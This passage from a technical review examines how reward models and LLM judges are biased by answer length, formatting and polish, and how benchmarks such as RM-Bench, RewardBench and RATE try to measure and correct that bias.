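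The style advantage s also includes some content. A correct chat answer averages 40 tokens in its concise version and 351 in its detailed one, so the concise version must leave out most of the information. A reward model that scores a long answer with one error higher than a 40-token correct one may be rewarding the additional information, which Hu and colleagues would count as part of quality. The gap is much smaller in code, where concise answers average 503 tokens and detailed ones 628. Removing the markdown cut the correct safety answers from 385 tokens to 172. The markup is unlikely to account for all of that, so GPT-4o probably removed text as well.

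Liu and colleagues also checked whether hard accuracy predicts the results of regression adjustment. They compared four reward models and the language models that other researchers had trained with them. The higher a reward model's hard accuracy on chat, the less its language model's Arena-Hard score fell when the benchmark controlled for style. Four cases is a small sample, but this result would be expected if training with a reward model that favors style produces a language model that relies on style.

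### Padding the wrong answer

Reward models score each answer separately, so the order of the answers doesn't matter in RM-Bench. Li and colleagues built a similar test for judges that compare two answers. It is part of their Conditional Accuracy Profiles, which report a judge's accuracy separately for each kind of error and each change in presentation.

The researchers started with 2,092 questions on medicine, law, maths, science, logic and general knowledge. GPT-4o expanded most of the known correct answers into explanations of three to five sentences, then wrote a flawed version of each answer with one of four types of error: an invented fact, a reversed logical relationship, a qualified claim stripped of its hedging, or a missing essential condition. Each type appears in 523 pairs. A separate GPT-4o call rated how hard each error was to spot, and the researchers regenerated any flawed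 answer whose error was too obvious, up to three times.

Each pair then appears in plain, polished and padded versions. Polishing makes the tone more formal and authoritative and changes the length by at most 20%. Padding roughly doubles the length of the flawed answer and leaves the correct one unchanged. Seven judges saw all 6,276 resulting pairs in both orders.

Li and colleagues count a judge as robust on a question only if it picks the correct answer in both the plain and the altered version, because a judge that is wrong both times is consistent but useless. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each judge meets this test. The hard subset contains the 245 questions on which at least one of the seven judges made a mistake, so its figures exaggerate how often the judges fail in general.

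| Judge | All: polished | All: padded | Hard: polished | Hard: padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.7 | 92.9 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.0 | 85.5 | 71.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0 | 85.3 | 77.5 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.2 | 82.0 | 71.4 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 95.0 | 64.0 | 73.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.8 | 51.0 | 15.9 | 10.6 |

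Padding hurt performance far more than polishing did, at least for the weaker judges. GPT-4o changed its verdict on a third of all questions when the flawed answer was padded, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on only 6%. But the two columns aren't directly comparable, because padding changes only the flawed answer and polishing changes both. Polished pairs stay on what RM-Bench calls the diagonal, where both answers share a style, so even a judge that strongly prefers formal prose has no reason to change its verdict. A high score on these pairs shows that a judge can still find the error in formal prose, but not that it would choose a plain correct answer over a polished wrong one.

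A judge may fail on the padded pairs because it prefers long answers, or because a planted error is harder to notice in twice as much text. The pairs also favor judges that prefer short answers, since the padded answer is always the wrong one. Padding the correct answer in half of the pairs would help with both problems. On those pairs, a judge that prefers long answers would do better, one that prefers short answers would do worse, and one that only overlooks errors in long texts would gain little.

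The robustness figures also seem to come from only one order, with the correct answer first. Llama 3.3-70B was right on both the plain and polished versions of 95.0% of questions, but its average accuracy on the plain pairs over both orders was 91.5%. The first figure could not be higher than the second if both covered the same verdicts. A judge that leans towards the first answer would look more robust here than it is.

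How hard the test is depends on which model plants the errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote new flawed answers for 200 of the questions, every judge did worse, by 17.8 points on average and by as much as 40 points on invented facts. GPT-4o had rated the two sets of errors as about equally subtle. The judges' ranking stayed nearly the same for most types of error, but not for omissions. A score of 90% on planted errors is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge would do on errors that another model makes.

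### Labels that rewriting can break

Li and colleagues warn that rewriting responses can invalidate labels that come from people's votes. Suppose voters preferred model A's bulleted travel plan to model B's plan in paragraphs. If a researcher turns both into plain prose, the label still favours A, although the same voters might now choose B. A judge that picks B would be marked wrong even though its verdict may be right.

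A second problem is that the original responses already differ in style. If A's answer is 300 words longer than B's, adding 150 words to B's narrows the gap to 150 words instead of creating one. The judge's verdict then reflects both the edit and the original difference. Li and colleagues therefore report no style or length results from padding or polishing pairs in MT-Bench or RewardBench.

They did polish and pad GPT-4o's *JudgeBench* pairs, which have neither problem, and used GPT-4o for the rewriting to avoid introducing another model's style.

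Even an objective label can become wrong if the edit changes the content. One of the four planted errors is made by removing hedges from a qualified claim, and the polishing prompt calls for a more authoritative tone. A rewriter that follows that prompt too closely could turn a careful, correct answer into an overclaim. Li and colleagues automatically checked the length of the polished versions, but a length check cannot detect whether a hedge such as "usually" has been removed.

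### Expansion and truncation pairs

Padding and shortening need different controls because each can change the amount of information. The expanded and truncated answers that Soumik used, described in the first section, work together to separate a love of length from sensitivity to content. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the 50 expansions without, in principle, adding any facts, while the 25 truncations keep about 40% of a detailed answer. Different kinds of judge should behave as follows:

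| Judge | Expansion pairs | Truncation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards length only | chooses the longer | chooses the longer |
| Rewards content only | declares a tie or chooses the shorter | chooses the longer |
| Notices neither | declares a tie | guesses |

The expansion pairs separate the first two kinds of judge. The truncation pairs rule out the third, so a score near zero on the expansion pairs cannot simply mean that the judge fails to tell responses apart. All five judges usually chose the complete answer, so none of them fits the last row.

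GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to rewarding only content, with expansion scores of −0.04 and −0.12. On 50 pairs, a score of −0.12 means the shorter answer won six more verdicts than the longer one, which could easily be chance. The scores also depended on the prompt, rising to +0.26 for GPT-4o and +0.06 for Claude when Soumik told the judges to reason step by step before deciding. A judge's length bias measured with one prompt may therefore differ from its bias under another.

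The two sets can't show how much content affects the verdicts of a judge such as Llama 3.3-70B, which has an expansion score of +0.44, because it could get a perfect score on the truncation pairs by always choosing the longer answer. Measuring the effect of content requires pairs in which the longer answer is worse, such as the padded pairs of Li and colleagues, where Llama changed its verdict on 34% of questions. GPT-4o changed its verdict almost as often on those pairs, although it showed no preference for length on the expansion pairs. One possible explanation is that Soumik allowed ties, while Li and colleagues made the judge pick a winner, so even a slight preference produced a verdict. GPT-4o may also have missed errors in the padded text.

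In 16 of the 50 pairs, the intended expansion was shorter than the original, so Soumik counted words and scored each verdict by actual length. Counting words does not establish whether the added words were neutral, and the next section describes length edits that readers did not accept as neutral.

### The same content in markdown and plain prose

Rewriting can also test formatting. Soumik compared markdown with plain prose, using both judges and human annotators. The two annotators, Soumik and a volunteer, chose the version they would rather read and use. One picked markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so neither format was clearly better to read.

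| Reader | Chose markdown | Chose prose | Markdown share of decided verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | not given here | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | not given here | – |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% | 3% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 57% |

The last column leaves out ties, which the annotators never used. Llama almost never chose prose, and its markdown rate was only 73% because it declared a tie on about a quarter of the pairs. GPT-4o favoured markdown exactly as much as the annotators did. With two annotators and 30 pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of at least 13 percentage points, but even a true rate of 70% would be well below the Gemini models' rates.

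The judges' preference between prose and markdown varied by topic. On a scale from −1 (always prose) to +1 (always markdown), Claude Sonnet 4 scored +1.00 on maths and factual questions and 0.00 on creative writing. GPT-4o scored +0.35 on maths and −0.45 on creative writing. A single coefficient for formatting, as in Arena's regression, would average over these differences. Some of the variation may be reasonable, since headers and lists help more in a technical answer than in a story. However, 30 pairs are too few to show whether people's preferences vary in the same way.

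### Rewriting twice

All these designs rely on the rewriter to change only the intended attribute. Reber and colleagues assume it will change other things too, and correct for those changes by rewriting each answer a second time. Their method, RATE, estimates how much an attribute such as length changes a reward model's score. They compare three estimators, given here with length as the attribute.

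The naive estimator involves no rewriting:

average score of long answers − average score of short answers

The single-rewrite estimator compares each answer with its rewrite:

short original: score(lengthened) − score(original)

long original: score(original) − score(shortened)

The double-rewrite estimator, which is RATE, replaces the original with a rewrite of the rewrite:

short original: score(lengthened) − score(lengthened, then shortened)

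long original: score(shortened, then lengthened) − score(shortened)

RATE averages the differences within each group, then weights the two averages by the groups' shares of the data.

Suppose padding an answer adds 0.1 to its reward model score, and the rewriter also fixes typos and untidy formatting without being told to, which adds 0.3. A short, untidy answer scores 2.0. The lengthened version scores 2.4 because it is longer and tidier, so the single-rewrite estimate is 0.4. Shortening the lengthened version removes the padding but not the tidying, and the score falls to 2.3. The double-rewrite estimate is 2.4 − 2.3 = 0.1, which is the true effect of padding.

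For an equally untidy long answer, the single-rewrite error has the opposite sign. The original scores 2.1 and the shortened, tidied version scores 2.3, so length appears to lower the score by 0.2. Averaging the estimates over equal numbers of short and long answers gives (0.4 − 0.2)/2 = 0.1, which is correct only because the short and long answers are equally untidy. If only the short answers are untidy, the single-rewrite average is 0.25. The double-rewrite estimate is 0.1 in both cases.

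Reber and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, the double-rewrite estimate is unbiased and approaches the true effect as the sample grows. The first is that the rewriter's unwanted changes follow the same distribution in both directions, so it is as likely to fix a typo when shortening as when lengthening. The second is that the score is a sum of two parts, one for the features affected by unwanted changes and one for everything else, including the target attribute. Fixing a typo must therefore add as much to the score of a long answer as to that of a short one. They describe these as sufficient conditions, meant to show that imperfect rewrites can work at all.

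### Tests with a known answer

To check the estimators, Reber and colleagues used cases in which the true effect should be close to zero. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much the opening vowel affected a reward model's score. When GPT-4o rewrote the openings, it also corrected the typos. One review with typos scored −7.6, rose to −5.6 when GPT-4o made it begin with a consonant, and stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o restored the vowel. For this review, the single-rewrite estimate is therefore that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, while the double-rewrite estimate is zero. As the researchers added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

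In a second test, they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model, since length should barely affect whether it calls a review positive. They resampled the reviews to increase the correlation between length and positive sentiment, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. As the correlation increased, the naive estimate of length's effect grew. The single-rewrite estimate stayed fairly small but became increasingly negative, and the double-rewrite estimate hardly moved.

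These results support the method where its assumptions are most plausible. GPT-4o fixes typos almost every time when rewriting in either direction, so the first assumption holds nearly automatically in the vowel test. The tests provide less evidence about unwanted changes that happen in only one direction.

### Length effects in real reward models

On leading reward models, the naive estimator gave a much larger effect for length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. The naive estimates were also larger for complexity and helpfulness, but smaller for positive sentiment.

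The paper's published samples show how a second rewrite changes the result. One short, carelessly typed answer about the history of shooter games scored 0.117, its longer rewrite scored 0.155, and the shortened version of that rewrite scored 0.147. The apparent effect of length is 0.038 when the longer rewrite is compared with the original, but 0.007 when compared with the shortened rewrite. Across the eight randomly chosen length samples, the average effect is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight texts are too few to estimate the effect, but the pattern fits the idea that the short originals were also untidier.

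NCSOFT designed its OffsetBias reward model to correct biases in an earlier model, FsfairX, including a preference for longer responses. According to RATE, OffsetBias reduced this preference by less than the naive estimate suggests, and it may have begun to penalise complexity.

RM-Bench includes the same two models. FsfairX scored 86.5% on easy comparisons and 43.3% on hard ones, and OffsetBias scored 84.6% and 50.2%. By the calculation used earlier, the advantage of a richer style fell by about a fifth, from 1.06 to 0.85 in log-odds. Both methods therefore show a modest improvement.

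RATE finds small effects of length, while RM-Bench finds that style can outweigh correctness. These results may not conflict, because the two papers edit responses very differently. RM-Bench's concise chat answers lose most of their content, and its richest style adds markdown as well as length. RATE prompts GPT-4o to make an answer longer or shorter and change nothing else. A reward model that gives higher scores to informative, formatted answers could easily show a large effect in RM-Bench and a small one in RATE.

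### Where the errors don't cancel

The second rewrite removes only the unwanted changes that appear on both sides of the comparison. Suppose GPT-4o adds a list, worth 0.2, whenever it lengthens an answer, and removes the list when it shortens the answer again. In the earlier example, the double-rewrite estimate becomes 0.3, of which 0.2 comes from the list rather than from length. New facts cause a similar problem, because a rewriter that adds information when lengthening may remove it when shortening.

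The second assumption can fail too. If tidying adds 0.3 to the scores of short answers but 0.5 to those of long ones, the tidy short version scores 2.3 and the tidy long version 2.6. RATE then reports a length effect of 0.3, although padding the untidy original would have added only 0.1. The estimate is correct for GPT-4o's tidy prose but not for the answers that the evaluator collected.

Some texts don't have the attribute. For example, a neutral question about folding clothes has no sentiment to reverse, and after GPT-4o rewrote one twice, the question became whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read samples to look for such cases, and use only data in which the attribute makes sense.

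The size of the change in length is also uncertain. RATE sorts answers into long and short, so its estimate applies to however many words GPT-4o adds or removes. If the first rewrite adds 100 words and the second removes only 50, the double-rewrite pair differs by half as much as the single-rewrite pair. The estimated effect could shrink for that reason alone, so an evaluator should report word counts for the original and both rewrites.

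Evaluators can partly check their own data with the resampling test by making length more or less correlated with another feature, such as sentiment, and seeing whether the estimate changes. If it does, the rewriting errors are not cancelling out. But the estimate can stay stable even when another change always accompanies the edit, such as the added list, because resampling the answers leaves that change in every pair.

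## Style cues that remain in matched test sets

Selecting or rewriting answers can leave unintended cues, such as a list in every longer answer. Test makers can look for these cues by training a simple classifier to guess which answer in each pair is labeled "better" without seeing the question. If the classifier guesses well, a judge could also score well on the test without noticing any difference in quality. Chen and colleagues ran this check on several public test sets, and their classifiers reproduced two-thirds of MT-Bench's human votes.

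### Guessing labels from the surface

Three predictors used only surface features of the text. The first used only the number of words. The second used ten simple measures, such as the number of line breaks and the share of digits and capital letters. The third used short sequences of characters. If word count alone predicts the label, the test maker needs to balance length. If only the character sequences predict it, the problem is in the wording.

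Each predictor is a logistic regression trained on four-fifths of the data and tested on the remaining fifth. Rotating the held-out fifth gives a prediction for every pair. The two answers appear in random order, so chance accuracy is 50%. As a check, the researchers shuffled the labels and refitted the predictors. Accuracy then reached at most 51.3%, so the procedure itself produces little accuracy above chance.

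The predictors can pick up some content. One of the ten measures counts hedges such as "may", and runs of characters can include a phrase like "I'm sorry". The predictors are also weak by design, so a set on which they score low may still contain cues that a stronger classifier would find.

### Single answers and pairs

A predictor can classify single answers as "better" or "worse", or it can compare both answers to a question and pick the better one. Classifying single answers can miss a cue, as these invented word counts show.

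| Question | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 120 | 180 |
| 3 | 360 | 540 |

Choosing the shorter answer in each pair is right every time, but no single length limit classifies more than four of the six answers correctly, because the shorter answer to question 3 is longer than the longer answer to question 1. In a large set where lengths vary much more between questions than within pairs, the best limit would do little better than chance.

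The paired figure is the relevant one for judges that compare two answers, because they see both. The table gives Chen and colleagues' results, including Cohen's kappa (0 at chance) for both versions of the test.

| Test set | Pairs | Kappa, single answers | Kappa, pairs | Accuracy, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 0.303 | 0.249 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 5,926 | 0.200 | 0.248 | 62.4% |
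| RM-Bench | 3,981 | 0.221 | 0.095 | 54.7% |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 2,575 | 0.300 | 0.348 | 67.4% |
| Corpus of scientific claims | 5,078 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 99.6% |

The last row shows how bad the problem can get. It covers a corpus by an overlapping group of authors, in which the label depends only on how each answer was generated.

Chen and colleagues argue that single-answer testing makes the public sets look sound, but their MT-Bench example compares a kappa of 0.30 on single answers with a percentage, 67.4%, on pairs. In kappa, MT-Bench changes only from 0.300 on single answers to 0.348 on pairs, and the kappas for RewardBench and RM-Bench are higher on single answers than on pairs.

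That should not happen with a good paired predictor. Such a predictor can apply a single-answer rule to both answers in a pair, follow it when it rates one better and the other worse, and guess at random otherwise. When every pair has one better and one worse answer, this gives the same accuracy as the single-answer rule. On such a set, a kappa of 0.303 corresponds to 65% accuracy and 0.221 to 61%. If both columns cover the same answers, as the published counts suggest, a surface-only rule can therefore get about 65% of RewardBench's pairs right and 61% of RM-Bench's. The paired accuracies for these two sets are probably too low.

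Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that reward models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark, which they wrote around new human prompts, than on its predecessor. But the surface-only predictor did equally well on both sets, so making a test harder for reward models doesn't necessarily remove its surface cues.

### Which RM-Bench pairs the check covered

Liu and colleagues' RM-Bench has 1,327 questions with nine comparisons each, for a total of 11,943 pairs. The check used 3,981 pairs, exactly three per question. This is consistent with pairing each correct answer only with the wrong answer in the same style, although neither paper confirms this.

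If so, the 54.7% covers only the comparisons in which style was equal by design. The full set of nine comparisons balances style differently, because a preference for the richer style helps in the three easy comparisons and hurts in the three hard ones.

Even the same-style pairs aren't perfectly matched in length. In chat, the detailed correct answers average 351 tokens and the detailed wrong ones 406. With markdown, the averages are 423 and 489. Inserting factual errors seems to have added about 16% to the length. In maths, the correct and wrong answers have almost identical average lengths.

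### Short answers in RewardBench

According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench requires the better answer to be no longer than the worse one. They found that picking the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of pairs and concluded that this requirement had reversed the length cue instead of removing it.

The imbalance is real, but this explanation for it is doubtful. In the same count, the better answer is the *longer* one in 40.3% of pairs, which would be impossible if the rule applied to the whole set. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes no such rule in its main text. The benchmark combines more than 20 subsets, and the only one named after length has 95 pairs, each pairing an answer from Llama 2 Chat 70B with one from Guanaco 13B.

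The 59.7% is also just 100% minus 40.3%, so it counts pairs of equal length as successes for the shorter answer. There could be many such pairs, because a third of RewardBench consists of correct and buggy versions of the same code, often only one or two tokens apart. However, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a separate study, supports the figure, reporting 60% accuracy for always choosing the shorter answer.

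They also found that the same rule is right 90% of the time on Chat Hard, a section of 456 pairs. Together, the two studies imply that the shorter answer is right in only about 54% of the remaining pairs, so most of the imbalance comes from Chat Hard. That section draws heavily on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, which can expose a judge that favors long answers but can't distinguish a careful judge from one that always picks the shorter answer. *JudgeSense* avoided this problem by balancing its pairs.

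### When a surface cue goes with quality

A label can be correct even when style cues predict it. In RewardBench's safety section, the right response is a refusal in 490 of 740 pairs, and refusals tend to be short and use stock phrases. A classifier can use those phrases to identify the right response, but a reward model that scores those refusals higher is also correct.

On MT-Bench, the labels are the votes themselves, and Chen and colleagues say their data can't separate a preference for style from quality that shows in surface features. The 67.4% is therefore not the share of votes that style caused.

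A judge's overall accuracy proves little when surface features alone can predict many of the labels. Chen and colleagues propose reporting "validation power", which is people's agreement with the labels minus that of the best surface-only predictor. If people agree with 80% of the labels and the predictor matches 67%, only 13 points remain in which a judge's accuracy could be evidence that it uses more than surface features.

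Splitting the pairs by whether the surface-only predictor guessed correctly would reveal more. Suppose two judges both agree with 80% of MT-Bench's votes. One could be right 80% of the time in both groups, while the other could be right 95% of the time where the cue points to the label and 49% of the time, no better than guessing, where it points the other way. Only the first judge is useful when the cue is missing.

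### Edits that people did not accept as neutral

A test set built by rewriting also depends on the edits being neutral. Most projects rely on the instructions to the rewriter or on an automatic check to ensure this, but Chen and colleagues asked people to check.

In their test, the judge has to decide whether a single sentence about a scientific finding claims more than the evidence supports. A model edited the sentences in ways that should leave the claim unchanged. Three annotators then saw each original and its edited version, without knowing which was which, and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence supported. Before collecting any labels, the researchers decided to exclude every type of edit on which pairs of annotators agreed less than 75% of the time.

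| Supposedly neutral edit | Sentences | Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the formatting | 20 | 1.000 | kept |
| Making the register more formal | 55 | 0.976 | kept |
| Reordering the clauses | 23 | 0.971 | kept |
| Padding | 59 | 0.689 | excluded |
| Elaboration | 33 | 0.404 | excluded |

Both excluded edits add length, and part of the problem was the padding. The model inserted phrases such as "in practice" and "as is well known", which look like filler but add claims that weren't in the evidence. In one batch of 46 lengthened sentences, most annotators thought the claim had changed in 31. Rewriting the instructions three times didn't help, but a program that rejected sentences containing any of a fixed list of such phrases reduced the number to 5.

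Agreement still didn't improve, because the annotators now disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changes the claim being made about it. When the model expanded "aerosols" to "aerosols, the artificially designed particles", two annotators generally thought the claim was the same and the third thought it was different. The third annotator was not careless, and agreed with the others 88% of the time on the main set, so competent readers can apparently disagree about this.

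Length is the hardest feature to vary alone because extra words usually add meaning, whereas an editor can bold text or move a clause without adding any words. The instructions allowed length to change by only 10%, far less than the doubling in some padding tests. Scientific sentences are unusually dense, so a chatty answer may be easier to pad. Appending the same harmless string to every answer avoids new claims, but models don't write that way, so a judge's reaction to the string may not predict its reaction to ordinary wordiness.

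Having another model check the edits is a weak safeguard. Chen and colleagues also made edits meant to exaggerate a claim, and a checking model detected a stronger claim in 24% of those that widened its scope and 9% of those that made it more confident. People didn't verify these particular pairs, so some of the edits may have failed. But in an earlier version, the checker rejected all 12 edits in a verified group that made claims more confident, each time noting the change but labelling it unimportant. A rewriter that drops a hedge while polishing an answer could easily pass such a check.

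### Ignoring style is not the same as noticing errors

A judge that gives every answer the same verdict has no style bias, but it also ignores meaning. To catch this failure, Chen and colleagues report two scores. Invariance is the share of neutral edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and sensitivity is the share of meaning-changing edits that change it. The constant judge scores 1 on invariance and 0 on sensitivity, and a judge that changes its verdict after every edit scores the reverse.

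The meaning-changing edits exaggerate the original claim by changing a few words. For example, an edit to "The method may improve performance in this basin" could extend the claim to all basins or delete "may". The researchers kept an edit only if most annotators agreed that it exaggerated the claim, which left 246 sentences. Seven judges graded the sentences, and the researchers converted each judge's grades to verdicts using a cut-off that gave that judge an invariance of at least 0.90.

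On average, the judges changed their verdict after 5.5% of the neutral edits (an invariance of 0.945) and 32% of the exaggerations (a sensitivity of 0.319), so they responded to meaning but missed most of the exaggerations. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, with a sensitivity of 0.561. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest sensitivity, 0.093, but one of the highest invariance scores, 0.979, so a test of style bias alone would have ranked it above Claude.

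The judges detected edits that widened a claim's scope more often than edits that strengthened its wording, with average sensitivities of 0.383 and 0.262 respectively. Deleting a hedge was the hardest change to detect, with a sensitivity of 0.210.

The low average may partly reflect how the researchers obtained verdicts. If a judge lowers its grade after an exaggeration but doesn't cross the cut-off, that counts as a miss. Requiring high invariance also favours cut-offs at which verdicts rarely change. For related reasons, Chen and colleagues describe the sensitivity figure as a lower bound. They call the invariance figure an upper bound because it covers only three kinds of edit. Both kinds that added length had failed the human check, so the 0.945 does not measure how the judges react to longer text.

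### A length correction on a set that favours short answers

Style cues in a test set can also affect how well a correction appears to work. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* is a regression adjustment for reward models that needs no labels or retraining. For each answer, it fits a line through the scores of answers of similar length, giving the most weight to those closest in length. It then subtracts the line's value at that answer's length, which is the estimated effect of length, from the answer's score. Because it fits a separate line around each length, it doesn't assume a particular curve, whereas AlpacaEval's formula does.

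The basic method assumes that longer answers are, on average, neither better nor worse than shorter ones. Huang and colleagues tested the method on 33 reward models using RewardBench, where that assumption is false. It raised the average score by 2.93 points, or by 3.11 when they first applied a fixed penalty per character.

Some of that gain could come from the test set. Most of these reward models favoured longer answers, so the correction mainly moves verdicts towards shorter ones, which RewardBench labels as better 60% of the time. The effect could be large on Chat Hard, where the shorter answer is labelled better in 90% of pairs. That section has 15% of the pairs but counts for a quarter of the score. If a correction switched 10% of Chat Hard verdicts to the shorter answer regardless of content, and the 90% rate held for those pairs, the section score would rise by 8 points and the overall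 score by 2. The gain would be smaller for a reward model with some skill, because the longer answers it prefers are right more often than longer answers in general.

Huang and colleagues partly tested this by multiplying the correction by a constant. A constant of 1.0 removes nearly all of the correlation between score and length, and larger constants make the reward models favour short answers. The average gain was highest, at 3.14 points, with a constant of 1.4. They explain that the ideal reward model for RewardBench should slightly favour short answers, because the shorter answer is right more often.

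Overcorrecting therefore helps slightly on this set. It added 0.21 points to the average gain, but the largest loss for any one reward model grew from 1.0 to 3.1 points. The experiment doesn't show how much of the original 2.93 points came from removing a bias and how much came from shorter answers being correct more often in this set. Separating the two would require a version of RewardBench in which the longer and shorter answers were each right half the time. Until someone runs that test, the claim that the correction benefits from the imbalance is a plausible inference.

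Other results suggest that the method also removes some real bias. Huang and colleagues used eight reward models to rank the language models on AlpacaEval, then compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's from August 2024. Calibration improved the rank correlation for six of the eight and lowered it for two. They also used calibrated scores to choose training examples for two language models. These models did slightly better on eight standard benchmarks than versions trained with the original scores. One, for example, averaged 61.9 instead of 60.5. Those benchmarks don't reward short answers the way RewardBench does.

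The gains from correcting for different features aren't additive. Adjusting for markdown alone gained 1.86 points, but adjusting for length and markdown together gained 2.58, which is less than adjusting for length alone gained. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the two features are correlated and the method gives them equal weight.

### Traces of the model that wrote the answer

When different models write the better and worse answers, a judge can get the label right by recognising the writer. In the easiest AlpacaEval subset of Lambert and colleagues' RewardBench, GPT-4 Turbo wrote all the better answers and Alpaca 7B all the worse ones. The benchmark's 447 maths pairs each contain a human-written solution and an incorrect one from a language model. The maths pairs and the three AlpacaEval subsets make up a quarter of RewardBench.

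JudgeBench uses the same model to write both answers in a pair, which removes style differences between models. But a model's instructions can also affect its style. RM-Bench's wrong chat answers, for example, grew longer when the prompt asked for errors.

RM-Bench's safety questions show how much a style cue in one section can affect accuracy on the whole set. In 284 of the 1,327 questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct refusal and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answer. A classifier that always recognised the Llama model's writing in those questions and guessed on the rest would be right 60.7% of the time, close to the 61% implied by the single-answer test. The safety section also contains 157 questions where refusing is wrong. A classifier that always chose the refusal in that section and guessed elsewhere would score 54.8%, almost exactly the published paired result. These matches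 may be coincidences, because neither paper reports surface-only accuracy by section. Publishing it would be an easy way to check whether a cue runs through the whole set.

### From constructed pairs to ordinary answers

Cues that predict labels in one set may not work in another. Chen and colleagues tried to train each surface-only predictor on one set and test it on another, but only 2 of 20 combinations had compatible labels. In those two, kappa fell to 0.157 and 0.109. This suggests that much of what the predictors had learned was specific to the training set, so removing the cues from one benchmark doesn't show which ones a judge will meet elsewhere.

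Matched construction also selects for cases that are easy to construct. Liu and colleagues kept 129 of 519 suitable chat prompts, and Chen and colleagues kept 342 of the 478 edited sentences their annotators checked. The discarded cases include many in which content and style were hard to separate, which are common in ordinary answers. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that their scores apply to the sentences they kept, not to the text a judge evaluates in practice.

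The size of the style difference can also vary between test sets. In RewardBench, 60% of pairs differ by less than 600 characters, compared with under 40% in AlpacaEval, where the answers come from many models. Huang and colleagues found that this affects the simplest length correction, which subtracts 0.001 points per character from each score. On RewardBench, the correction raised the average score by 2.2 points. On AlpacaEval's answers, it helped most of the reward models, but the correlation between one model's ranking and Chatbot Arena's fell from 0.91 to 0.64. The penalty was far too strong for large differences in length, though about right for small ones.

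The most direct check on a constructed test is whether high scores on it predict good results in use. Lambert and colleagues left that question open in 2024, and Malik and colleagues report that scores on *RewardBench 2* correlate highly with performance in later applications. This is good evidence that the benchmark is useful, but it doesn't prove that reward models score well by judging content, because a style cue favoured by both the benchmark and the later evaluations would also raise the correlation.

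## Combining matched pairs, regression and human labels

Regression adjustment covers every answer a model wrote, but it can't separate a judge's preference for length from the quality that often comes with length. Matched construction can separate them, but only on answers that someone managed to match or rewrite. Evaluators can combine the two by using constructed pairs to estimate how the judge reacts to style, and ordinary comparisons to measure how much the models' styles differ. They can then use human labels to measure the judge's remaining error.

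### Regression inside matched pairs

Matching can leave small differences in style, mostly in the same direction. In the earlier example, model A's answers were still 0.15 standard deviations longer than B's on average, which gave A an advantage of 0.12 in log-odds. A logistic regression on the matched pairs can subtract this advantage if it includes a term for the remaining length difference.

A wrong slope, like a wrong curve, causes little error when the remaining differences are small. If the true slope is 0.4 instead of 0.8, subtracting 0.12 removes 0.06 too much, an error of about 1.5 percentage points.

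However, pairs of nearly equal length contain little information about the slope. If the remaining length differences average 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the adjustment makes the standard error 1.8 times as large. An analyst can avoid most of that loss by choosing pairs so that A's answer is longer in about half of them. The analyst can also take the slope from the unmatched data. That slope may partly reflect quality, but multiplying it by only 0.15 limits the resulting bias.

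AdapAlpaca could use the same correction, because Hu and colleagues match answers only within 200-word bands. A regression across many models could include the remaining length difference within each band, and a constant for each band to account for differences in strength between the reference answers.

### Subtracting an effect measured on edited answers

The slope in an ordinary regression mixes the judge's bias with the effect of better content. An evaluator can replace it with an effect measured by editing:

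corrected log-odds = raw log-odds − (edit effect × observed style difference)

To measure the edit effect, the evaluator samples the models' own answers, changes their length but not their content, and has the judge compare each version with the same opponent. The effect per unit of length is the change in the log-odds of winning divided by the change in length. Comparing two rewrites, as Reber and colleagues do, helps keep accidental improvements out of the estimate.

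This correction can distinguish the two scenarios that produced identical verdicts earlier. The model won 55.0% of comparisons on the half of prompts where the answers were equally long, and 73.1% on the half where its answers were one unit longer.

| Edit effect | Corrected result at equal length | Corrected result when one unit longer | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2, or 55.0% | 1.0 − 0 = 1.0, or 73.1% | 64.0% |
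| 0.8 | 0.2, or 55.0% | 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, or 55.0% | 55.0% |

An ordinary regression would subtract 0.8 in both cases. If the edit effect is smaller than the regression slope, the difference estimates how much of the slope comes from something that accompanies length, such as extra content.

The estimated edit effect has a margin of error. Suppose the evaluator pads 400 answers and their win rate rises from 55.0% to 73.1%. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, the effect would be 0.8 ± 0.3 in log-odds, and the corrected overall win rate could be between 51% and 59%. Judging the same answers before and after padding usually narrows that range, but an evaluator who treats 0.8 as exact will still overstate their confidence in the result.

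The correction also assumes that the judge reacts to natural differences in style as it does to the edits. This transfer assumption can fail if the padding is clumsier than ordinary wordiness, if extra length matters less once an answer is already long, or if the judge rewards length in essays but not in code. Natural style differences also occur together. A model that writes more may also add lists, and an edit that changes only length won't capture the effect of the lists.

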